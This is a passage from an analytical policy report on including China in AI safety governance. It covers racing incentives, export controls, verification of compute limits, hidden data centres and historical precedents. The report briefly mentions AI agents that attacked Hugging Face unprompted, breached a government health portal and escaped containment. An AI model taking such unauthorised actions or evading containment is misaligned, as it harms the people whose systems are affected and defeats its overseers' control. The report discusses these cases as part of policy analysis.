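| A restrains | −2, −2 | −14, +2 |
| A races | +2, −14 | −10, −10 |

If both show restraint, each loses 2 because useful technology arrives later. If both race, each loses 10, mainly because a disaster becomes more likely. If only A races, it gains 2 because its advantage over B outweighs the danger. B loses 14 because it falls behind and still faces the risk from A's models.

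If B shows restraint, A gets +2 by racing and −2 by showing restraint. If B races, A gets −10 by racing and −14 by showing restraint. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get −10, although both would prefer −2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a promise to show restraint doesn't solve it, because each would still do better by breaking it.

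Now suppose that each bloc can detect cheating and punish it, perhaps by cutting off trade, so that racing alone brings −3 instead of +2. If B restrains itself, A now does better by doing the same, because it gets −2 rather than −3. Neither bloc gains by racing alone, so mutual restraint is stable.

Mutual racing is also still stable, because a bloc that stopped while the other continued would go from −10 to −14. Each side therefore needs some confidence in the other before it will hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 80% likely to do the same. At exactly 80%, both choices average −4.4, since restraint gives 0.8 × −2 + 0.2 × −14 and racing gives 0.8 × −3 + 0.2 × −10. A harsher punishment that left a lone racer with −7 instead of −3 would lower the required confidence to about 44%.

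A seat could help build that confidence, since officials who meet regularly can explain what their companies are doing. But it wouldn't change the incentives unless it came with a way to detect cheating.

### What the table leaves out

An agreement with Beijing wouldn't remove the competitive pressure among American AI companies. Amodei says that the leading ones are rarely more than a few months apart, so they would be under pressure from one another even if China had no AI industry. Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

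Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China may reject a limit that would keep it behind, and the United States may reject one that would let China catch up.

Governments may also disagree with the payoffs. If a president thought mutual racing would mean a loss of only 1 for each side, he would prefer it to restraint with a loss of 2, and there would be nothing to negotiate. Donald Trump seems to think this way. He opposes a slowdown because he wants to preserve the lead over China, and says that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

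The −14 for falling behind is also open to doubt. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. He points out that manufacturing, energy and alliances also determine a country's strength. If the payoff for falling behind were −9, a bloc would do better to hold back even while the other raced, because its payoff for racing would be −10.

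Finally, the table describes a single choice, but governments and companies make these decisions repeatedly. They can start with a small delay and see how others respond. Repetition makes cooperation easier, as long as no single round gives one side a decisive advantage.

### Agreeing among allies first

The alternative that has attracted the most attention is Amodei's (2026). In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was persuaded by the fact that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and by an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had carried out without being told to.

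Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. He added that the steps needn't happen strictly in this order.

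There are good reasons to start with allies. A smaller group with similar laws can agree sooner, and it could then offer China rules that had already worked in practice. Such an agreement would also address the race between American companies. It would still need government help, because Amodei expects some forms of coordination between companies to be legally difficult.

The immediate obstacle is the American government. Trump rejected the slowdown, citing competition with China as a reason. His use of this racing argument suggests that Chinese restraint could make American restraint easier to defend.

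China's participation might not be enough, because some people who invoke China have other reasons to oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell him that America must win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument about China in an essay against AI safety regulation. Someone who thinks such rules are bad for business would probably still think so if China signed up to them.

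The Chinese state newspaper Global Times wrote that Amodei's plan was meant to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have instead joined Western colleagues in asking for red lines that other countries could check. Neither position is easy to reconcile with a plan in which democracies write the rules and China accepts them afterwards. Beijing might join late if the rules served its interests, but it could object that it had no part in writing them.

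### Restraining China through chips

Export controls could limit Chinese AI without Beijing's consent, since a company with too few chips can't train the largest models whatever its government has signed. Testifying for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Amodei also wants stronger measures against the theft and unauthorised distillation of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

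Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures because they would weaken companies it competes with, but whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

The controls haven't kept Chinese developers more than about a year behind. Chhabra blames weak enforcement rather than the idea itself, saying the Biden administration didn't act decisively or quickly enough. That could be right, and without the controls China might have caught up by now. The tighter rules the Commerce Department introduced in November 2026 offer a partial test. If stronger controls work as their supporters expect, the gap should widen as Chinese companies train new models under the new rules.

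The value of a delay depends on how long the competition lasts. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper, the first being that transformative AI will arrive within two years, so the decisive events must happen in that time. Holding China back by a year could settle the outcome if Anthropic is right, but a decade-long competition would give China time to develop its own chips, and the controls give it a strong reason to.

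Chip controls also can't make a company test its models or keep dangerous ones private, and they may make agreement on these measures harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China, including American efforts to slow Chinese companies, has held up an international framework for safe AI.

Washington could instead offer to relax some export controls in return for verified restraint. Amodei seems to rule this out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China would then have to accept limits on its AI without getting the chips it wants, so it would need to believe the limits were worth having for its own safety.

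### Using the lead to slow down

A country with a long enough lead can slow down on its own and stay ahead, but the American lead over China is shorter than the extra time Amodei hopes for. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He estimates that the lead is rarely longer than a year, and Epoch put it at about four months in the first part of 2026. The United States could gain that much time only by widening the lead, giving it up or persuading China to slow down too.

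Smaller delays fit within a four-month lead. Anthropic's postponement of at least six weeks takes up about a third of it. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Ninety days is three-quarters of the lead, but the wait would delay progress by less than that because researchers could continue to use older models.

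The lead might also survive a slowdown better than these figures suggest. Chinese developers learn from American models through published research and distillation. If American progress slowed, they would have less to learn from, although no one knows how much this would hold them back.

Critics disagree about whether even small delays make sense. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump and thinks a slowdown would help Beijing. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself.

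Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the delays are far too small. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he needs to stop the car. If Häggström is right, no realistic lead would be long enough. A complete stop would also need China's cooperation more than any other policy would, because a developer that carried on would face no competition.

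### Which agreements need China?

| Agreement | Does it need China? |
|---|---|
| Limits on training or on models' abilities | Yes, before Chinese developers reach the limit |
| Rules on publishing open-weight models | Yes, because many of the leading developers are Chinese |
| Warnings about incidents | Only for incidents that begin in China or affect it |
| Shared testing methods | No |
| Evaluators inside American and European companies | No |
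| Joint defences against AI cyberattacks | No |

A limit on training could take effect before China accepted it. If the limit were set at the current American frontier, Chinese developers would need at least several months to reach it, and governments could negotiate in the meantime. That is a short time to negotiate a treaty, so talks would have to begin at about the same time as the limit.

The effect of a limit also depends on what it measures. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would have stopped xAI from training Grok 4, if Epoch's estimate is right, but would have allowed Kimi K2.5, which is about as capable. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, was also well below that cap. Chinese companies could accept such a cap without giving up much and continue to catch up. A limit based on measured abilities would treat similar models alike, although testers would find it harder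 to apply.

In either case, the agreement depends on Chinese developers' restraint, which their government's participation doesn't guarantee. China signed the Bletchley Declaration without accepting any limit on its companies. It could also restrict them under its own laws without joining an international agreement.

Shared testing requires much less from Beijing. Anyone can test a model whose parameters are public, so Britain and the United States could examine Kimi K3 without the Chinese government's cooperation. But to test a closed Chinese model before its release, they would need access from the company, which might need official permission.

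Incident warnings would work partly without China. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely reason to use the new channel between Washington and Beijing. VOA also mentions an OpenAI agent that breached a health data portal belonging to the Australian government. A warning system among allies could have dealt with that case, but it would not help with an agent that escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai.

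## What would other countries risk by including China, and can the form of participation limit it?

Including China would expose other countries to four main risks. The Chinese government might break its promises. Shared safety work might help Chinese developers build stronger models. Talks might produce weaker rules or turn into bargaining over chips. Participation might also lend respectability to a government that uses AI for surveillance and censorship. Limiting the form of participation can greatly reduce the risk of leaks and stalled talks, but it does less to prevent cheating because inspectors can't yet rule out hidden data centres.

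### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

People who doubt that China would keep an AI agreement often cite one from September 2015. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own companies. The agreement didn't cover ordinary spying on governments and armies.

The main data come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), which the American security company FireEye published nine months later. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, FireEye found 262 successful break-ins by 72 suspected China-based groups between early 2013 and June 2016, 182 of them at American companies. Thirteen groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

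According to an article by a FireEye contributor in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the company counted more than 60 active operations against American targets in 2013, just over 30 in early 2015, about two dozen shortly before the agreement and a handful afterwards. If a handful means five, about two-thirds of the fall came before the two presidents reached their agreement.

American pressure probably explains some of that earlier fall. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies such as U.S. Steel and Westinghouse, and FireEye dates the decline from the middle of that year. Fortune (2016) reports that Kevin Mandia of FireEye also credited the threat of sanctions that came just before the agreement. But Xi was tightening central control over military hackers at the same time, which could have reduced unauthorised theft without American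 pressure.

Observers disagreed about what the figures meant. An article in Lawfare treated the agreement as a success, with theft of American intellectual property close to zero. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that hackers might have become harder to detect. It also cited the security company Kaspersky, which found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in early 2016. Those attacks would not have broken the agreement with Washington, but they suggest that some hackers had changed targets. Another article in The Cipher Brief reported a common suspicion that China had temporarily changed tactics, since it had never admitted to the spying it promised to stop.

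American officials were cautious too. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, testified in January 2017 that China was still spying on American businesses, according to SC Media. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security, with stealing business secrets. The Justice Department said the alleged theft broke the 2015 commitment.

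The record therefore partly supports the objection. Under the threat of sanctions, China seems to have reduced one kind of theft for a couple of years, then resumed it as relations worsened. The agreement was also weakly designed. *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement* (Mussington, 2015) criticised it within months for having no system to check whether each side complied.

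Private security companies partly filled that gap, and the Lawfare article argues that their evidence encouraged China to comply. An AI agreement couldn't rely on this kind of help to the same extent, because a secret training run in China wouldn't leave traces on foreign companies' computers, as hacking does.

### A banned gas from eastern China

China's record on the ozone layer is more encouraging. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end almost all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, scientists reported that global emissions had been rising again since about 2012. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China.

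The violation went on for several years, but once other countries had evidence, the Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. By 2019, emissions from the region had fallen to about their earlier level. Beijing probably hadn't ordered the production, since foam makers had their own reason to use a cheap banned gas.

An AI agreement would also depend on both companies and the state. Beijing could sign in good faith and still fail to notice that a developer in Hangzhou was breaking a limit. Wind carried CFC-11 abroad, where it could be detected, but AI chips produce no comparable evidence. Foreign governments would therefore need access to Chinese data centres, or other ways of finding out what happens in them.

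### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a country declares and looking for what it might hide. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that a developer trained the model it says it trained, and that the model meets the rules, for example by passing a safety test. They must also check that known data centres did no undeclared work and that the country has no secret data centres.

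Inspectors could already do some of this at declared sites by counting the chips and returning without warning to see whether any had moved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of possible methods, rates physical inspections as currently deployable but says they need a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that countries could take less than two years to set up joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. American and Soviet inspectors similarly watched the gates of missile factories.

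Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. Ten thousand chips could be answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out:

- **Features in the chip.** The chip keeps a secure record of its work.
- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
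- **Physical sensors.** Meters record power use, and inspectors repeat parts of the declared training to see whether they get the same result.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get around all three until engineers have done much more work on them. Some of the technology doesn't exist yet. The methods closest to ready are staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Their reliability is uncertain, especially in China, where an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a hidden data centre could face prosecution.

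A tap that recorded all of a data centre's network traffic could give a rival the parameters of an unreleased model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would show one country that another is keeping the rules while protecting both countries' most important secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper from June 2026, proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world with equipment that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. The paper doesn't address undeclared sites.

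The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't confirm, and that inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. This would be technically simple but very expensive for their owners.

### What inspectors could miss

Hidden data centres are the harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a site would have to be to escape detection by foreign governments, measuring its size against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip.

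A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually see. A site with 1,000 can use cooling units like those on hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all those below it. However, the test included only four of these smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

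These limits apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

Records of chip sales provide another check. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for worldwide, which would still be enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

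How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. The table assumes that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and that training uses 40% of that capacity.

| Hidden site | How visible is it? | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Hard to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 H100s | Usually visible unless concealed | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
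| 1,000 H100s | Resembles an ordinary building | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten list four draft agreements with strict limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations for a single model. A concealed site of 10,000 chips would take eight years to exceed the highest limit but only three days to exceed the lowest. A site that looked like a supermarket could exceed the lowest limit in a month.

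A limit of 10²⁷ would therefore be much easier to verify, but it is about 15 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, so it would not have restricted any model whose training this report has discussed. Developers also need less computing power each year to reach the same ability. If governments lowered the limit to keep up, the sites they had to monitor would eventually be too small to find.

Tracking chips from the factory is more promising for future supply. One Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory those chips need. But tracking wouldn't find chips that disappeared before the agreement began, and China is trying to build its own supply. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't resolve how Washington and Beijing would check each other's domestic enforcement.

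Governments could begin with a smaller commitment, such as declaring large data centres and allowing a few trial inspections. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The results helped bring into force a 1974 treaty, signed but not yet ratified, that limited the size of underground tests.

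Other countries would lose little if China cheated during a trial, because they wouldn't yet have slowed their own companies in return. The trial would show whether inspectors got the access they had been promised, though it couldn't rule out hidden sites in China.

### Could safety work make Chinese models stronger?

Even if China kept its promises, cooperating might still help it catch up. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in technical cooperation: the research might make all AI systems more capable, help one country more than the other, expose secrets outside AI, or give a partner a chance to sabotage shared equipment.

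Joint tests of hacking ability, for example, are high-risk. Testers try to get the best performance they can from a model, because a weak attempt might make a dangerous model look safe. Their techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and later became part of how some systems work. If British experts taught a Chinese laboratory how to get an agent through a simulated company network, they might also teach it to build a better hacking agent.

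The tests would contain sensitive information too. A realistic exercise about attacks on power stations has to reflect how real power stations are protected. Any developer who wants a model to have a dangerous ability could also use a set of difficult, well-designed tasks to measure progress towards it.

Research on verification is much safer. A method for confirming how many operations a developer used to train a model doesn't make the model more capable. Both countries also have more reason to trust a method if their own scientists helped design it. The main remaining danger is that one side could insert a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws.

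They also consider shared procedures fairly safe. For example, two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident without showing each other any models. They could also write general standards for protecting a model's parameters from theft while keeping their own security arrangements secret.

These are judgements based on how each kind of research works, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't measure how much information past cooperation had leaked. Much knowledge already crosses the border without official talks. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign authors. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own hacking tests. Excluding the Chinese government from a testing network would protect unpublished methods, but it wouldn't undo the sharing that happens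 through joint papers and published tests.

Members could sensibly admit Chinese experts to work on verification, definitions and reporting, but keep them out of joint tests of dangerous abilities. Members could still tell China that a particular model had failed a test without explaining how they had made it fail. Even that might reveal that an attack was possible, so they would need to decide case by case whether to share a result.

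### Locks for Soviet bombs

American officials faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. The United States had placed bombs at allied air bases in Europe, and at some bases a lone American sentry guarded a bomb already loaded on an allied aircraft. Engineers developed a combination lock, later called a permissive action link, that kept a crew from arming the weapon without the right code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks installed on weapons assigned to NATO forces.

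Soviet weapons could reach American cities, and a launch by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many people as one ordered by Moscow. Americans would therefore be safer if the Soviet Union used such locks, even if it gave nothing in return. According to Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the United States was able to share the basic designs because both countries saw the benefit and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

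Engineers built later locks deeper into the warhead to stop a thief from bypassing them, so explaining them fully would have revealed more about the weapon. Whether it is wise to help with safety can therefore change as the technology develops.

There was also an argument against sharing even a simple lock. Soviet leaders might have become more willing to keep weapons ready for use if they felt sure nobody could fire them without permission. Similarly, a method that made AI agents more obedient would reduce accidents, but it might also lead an army to give them more tasks.

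The most obvious AI equivalent is containment, the methods that keep an agent inside its test environment. OpenAI's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both got past such restrictions in 2026. Britain and the United States would benefit if Chinese laboratories contained their agents better, just as Americans would have benefited from Soviet locks. The engineers of the 1960s had a working device to share, but AI developers are still looking for containment methods that work, so cooperation would mean joint research.

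The precedent also applies poorly to limits on training, because a country that delays its models in return for a Chinese delay needs to know whether China has delayed its own. The United States didn't need to know whether Soviet engineers had installed the locks, because it had given up nothing in exchange.

When China began working with Americans on nuclear matters, it was further behind the United States than it is in AI now. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and security that was eager to learn, while the United States led in all three. Helping a country that is far behind is easier than helping one whose AI models trail by a few months.

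That cooperation has proved fragile, too. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

### Would a larger forum agree on less?

Most international bodies try to decide by consensus, so each new member can block a rule. Suppose a network has ten members and each has a 95% chance of accepting a strict testing rule. If they decide independently, all ten will accept it about 60% of the time. Adding an eleventh member with a 50% chance of accepting would reduce this to about 30%.

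The AI summits offer some support for this, since China signed the general text at Bletchley but not the more specific one at Seoul. If the ministers in Seoul had needed China's agreement, they might have had to remove the section on risk thresholds.

But vague texts have other causes, such as the number of governments that the New Delhi declaration had to suit. Nobody can tell from the summits how much China's presence weakened a text, because Chinese officials were negotiating alongside dozens of others.

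A group can also avoid the problem by not requiring unanimity. If nine members of a network want stricter tests, they can adopt them among themselves and let the others join later. China's refusal would then reduce the tests' coverage but not block them.

### Would Beijing bargain for chips?

China might also use safety talks to seek concessions on other issues. It complained about American technology restrictions at the Geneva talks in 2024, and it could offer better cooperation on safety in return for more advanced chips. If Washington accepted, Chinese developers might gain computing power straight away in exchange for promises that are hard to check.

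There seems to be no public evidence that Beijing has made this a condition of the new AI dialogue. But InfoCom reports that the September package that included the incident channel also covered lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and American concerns about rare earth supplies. Negotiators who handle all of these issues can easily trade one for another.

China has also stopped talks to show displeasure. In August 2022 it suspended several military and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China has sometimes been unwilling to talk during crises, when a hotline is most useful.

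Bargaining is dangerous for the other countries when they exchange something permanent for a promise China could easily withdraw, but it isn't always bad for them. If Washington traded chips for verified restraint, it could release the chips gradually and stop if China blocked the inspectors.

### Two limited forms of participation

A bilateral channel and an outer tier of a larger network would both limit these problems, but in different ways. The network of AI safety institutes currently has no outer tier for China, so the middle column describes one its members could create.

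| | Bilateral channel | Outer tier of a testing network | Full membership of a testing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What China would learn | What the other government chooses to report | General methods and selected results | Unpublished methods and joint test results |
| Could China block decisions? | Yes, those the two governments make together | No | Yes, if members decide by consensus |
| Role of other countries | None | Full members decide what to share | Equal to China's |
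| Likely effect of a crisis | Talks may stop | Other members can keep working | Disputes may spread through the network |

A bilateral channel is better for urgent warnings because it involves only two governments. It also keeps China out of the allies' work on testing. But Britain or Kenya would depend on Washington to pass on a warning about a danger to them.

VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the current relationship could support. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

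Even a simple warning can carry sensitive information. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network through an unknown software flaw, the warning might reveal the flaw to people who could use it against others. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected such information. The two governments could first say which systems were affected and how to stop the attack, and hold back the technical details until the flaw was fixed.

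In an outer tier, Chinese experts could help with slower work, such as writing definitions or comparing safety tests in Mandarin, while full members kept their hacking and biological tests private. If the cooperation went well, members could admit China to further projects one at a time. If China misused what it learned, they could remove it from those projects without closing the whole network.

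### Lending respectability to surveillance

Even if China kept every promise and learned no secrets, giving it a place among the countries that decide what safe AI means could help Beijing present its own practices as normal. The Chinese government uses AI to censor speech and watch its citizens. Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that police in Xinjiang were using a system that collected residents' personal information and flagged people for investigation. In 2022 the UN human rights office said China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups there might amount to crimes against humanity.

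Supporters of including China usually reply with the example of US-Soviet arms control. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed a treaty with it in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles. He kept raising human rights, and he met Soviet dissidents during a 1988 summit in Moscow. American and Soviet negotiators could agree that a nuclear war would be bad for both countries without approving of each other's governments.

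The reply is strong for talks about accidents, because refusing a warning about an escaped AI agent would not help people in Xinjiang. China also has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so a place on an AI incident channel could add only a little to its standing.

The comparison with missiles doesn't hold when governments discuss wider rules, because AI is a tool of everyday censorship. Chinese safety standards already include rules on political speech. A joint standard on "harmful content" could put criticism of the Communist Party in the same category as help with bomb-making. Countries that agreed to it would then be endorsing censorship as well as letting China take part.

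Technical standards can create the same difficulty. Bucknall and colleagues note that World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. They argue that when Chinese organisations have promoted standards from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to their own advantage, these rules give China cover to impose those standards on foreign companies. They consider such misuse an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

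Verification could also help a government watch its own people. A register of everyone who rents AI chips would show Beijing which researchers were doing what. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and they suggest restricting it to projects that use thousands of chips. That limit would exempt most university researchers and small companies.

China's participation would be safest on these grounds in a body with a narrow purpose, such as preventing AI from causing mass casualties or escaping control. Members would leave political speech, policing and identity checks out of any common rules. Democratic governments could continue to impose sanctions over Xinjiang while taking part. They would also need to avoid calling China a responsible AI power merely because it attended, since that would give Beijing the endorsement that critics fear.

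### Would China accept a limited seat?

A form of participation that protects other countries may not appeal to Beijing. In an outer tier, China would follow rules that others had written, but it argues that all countries should have an equal say. It might accept if the work was useful and the tier was open to any country that met published conditions, but would be less likely to accept a tier created for China alone.

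Beijing also has reasons to doubt American promises. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. In AI, the United States stopped backing the International AI Safety Report after one edition, and it tightened chip controls less than two months after the two presidents agreed to the new dialogue. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether a new president would keep to a limit that the previous one had accepted.

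Governments also worry about falling behind. Baker and colleagues, citing research by Matt Sheehan, write that the Chinese government has retreated from stricter proposals on AI safety, amid arguments in China that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. American politicians similarly fear falling behind China. Effective verification would ease both fears. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement's political chances can depend on whether countries can verify compliance.

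But the inspections could hurt China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks on exported chips could test the methods needed for later AI agreements. These checks include visits to data centres and video tours directed by an auditor. Inspectors could also find smuggled Nvidia chips and give Washington the evidence to punish the companies that bought them. A Chinese company with such chips would have a strong reason not to declare them, even if it had no plans to break a safety limit.

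Governments could deal with this by using international inspectors who report only on compliance with the safety agreement, or by promising not to penalise companies for chips they declare at the start. Under either approach, the United States would have to overlook some violations of its export controls. It would also have to let inspectors China trusts into data centres run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies, since China is unlikely to accept checks that apply only to Chinese data centres.

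## Does the origin of researchers bear on which states should have a seat?

Where researchers took their first degree has almost no bearing on which governments should sit on an AI safety body. Where they work matters more, because a government can regulate the laboratories on its territory but not the foreign companies that employ its emigrants. Researchers who know both China and the United States may make talks easier, although Soviet and American scientists managed to hold talks with very little shared background. The figures on origin are more useful for decisions about visas and hiring.

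### The missing step

Written out in full, the argument from talent to a seat goes like this:

1. Chinese-origin researchers write a large share of the leading AI papers.
2. People who do a large share of the work should have a say in governing its risks.
3. The Chinese government speaks for Chinese-origin researchers.
4. The Chinese government should therefore have a seat.

The Chinese government doesn't speak for Li, the invented Tsinghua graduate who works for Google in California. It can't inspect her employer or change her research, and she may no longer be a Chinese citizen. The counts do support the claim about papers, and someone could reasonably accept that people who do the work should have a say. If Li deserves a say, she could have one directly, for example by advising on a scientific report.

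Supporters of a seat for China can argue from talent without claiming that Beijing speaks for these researchers. They can say that a country deserves a voice because of what its people contribute (the desert argument), that talent is evidence of what China can build (the capability argument), or that shared language and training make agreement easier (the channel argument).

### Has China earned a voice?

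If emigrants' work strengthens their home country's claim to a seat, it should do so for every country. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 11% of researchers at American institutions in 2019 had a first degree from India, the same as the European share, while the Chinese share was 27%. On this measure, India's claim would be about two-fifths as strong as China's.

Membership in the network of AI safety institutes does not follow how many leading AI researchers come from each country. Kenya was a founding member and India was not, although Kenya has far fewer such researchers. India hosted the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, and its case for hosting didn't depend on how many of its graduates worked in California. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, India's share of top researchers fell by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and no Indian institution made the top 30 in either year. That decline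 does not seem a good reason to give India less say in governing AI.

It is also unclear who should get credit for an emigrant's work. Li went to school and university in China, may have learned to do research at an American university, and uses computers that Google pays for. China may be owed something for her education. In the 1970s the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed taxing skilled emigrants to compensate the countries they had left. But a claim to compensation doesn't imply a vote on how Google tests its models.

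The desert argument has another weakness when the subject is safety. Applied to pollution, it would give the largest polluters the most say over pollution limits.

A rival view is that people affected by AI should have a voice regardless of what they publish. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) makes this case for economically marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. People there often depend on AI systems that are trained on Western data and fit local conditions badly. Yet most of their governments had no part in frameworks such as the OECD's AI principles.

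These countries publish little at the main conferences, partly because their universities lack computing equipment and specialised staff. In low-income countries, only 27% of people have internet access. A rule that rewarded publications would therefore exclude these countries for the same reasons that they depend on other countries' AI. Excluding them would also mean losing their knowledge of particular risks. The African Union's 2024 strategy, for example, covers electronic waste and the threat data centres pose to water supplies.

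This view also gives China a claim, since about 1.4 billion people live there, but the claim would be just as strong if no Chinese researcher had ever published at NeurIPS. China's population is a good reason to include it in a broad forum such as the UN's Global Dialogue, to which it already belongs, but a poor reason to admit it to a small testing network, because Nigeria and Brazil could make the same case.

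### What researchers in China can build

The capability argument is better, but it depends on researchers who work in China, whatever their origin. If every Chinese-origin researcher in California retired tomorrow, American companies would lose much of their staff, while DeepSeek could carry on as before. And if everyone at DeepSeek had grown up in Brazil, other governments would have the same reason to negotiate with Beijing, because DeepSeek would still operate under Chinese law.

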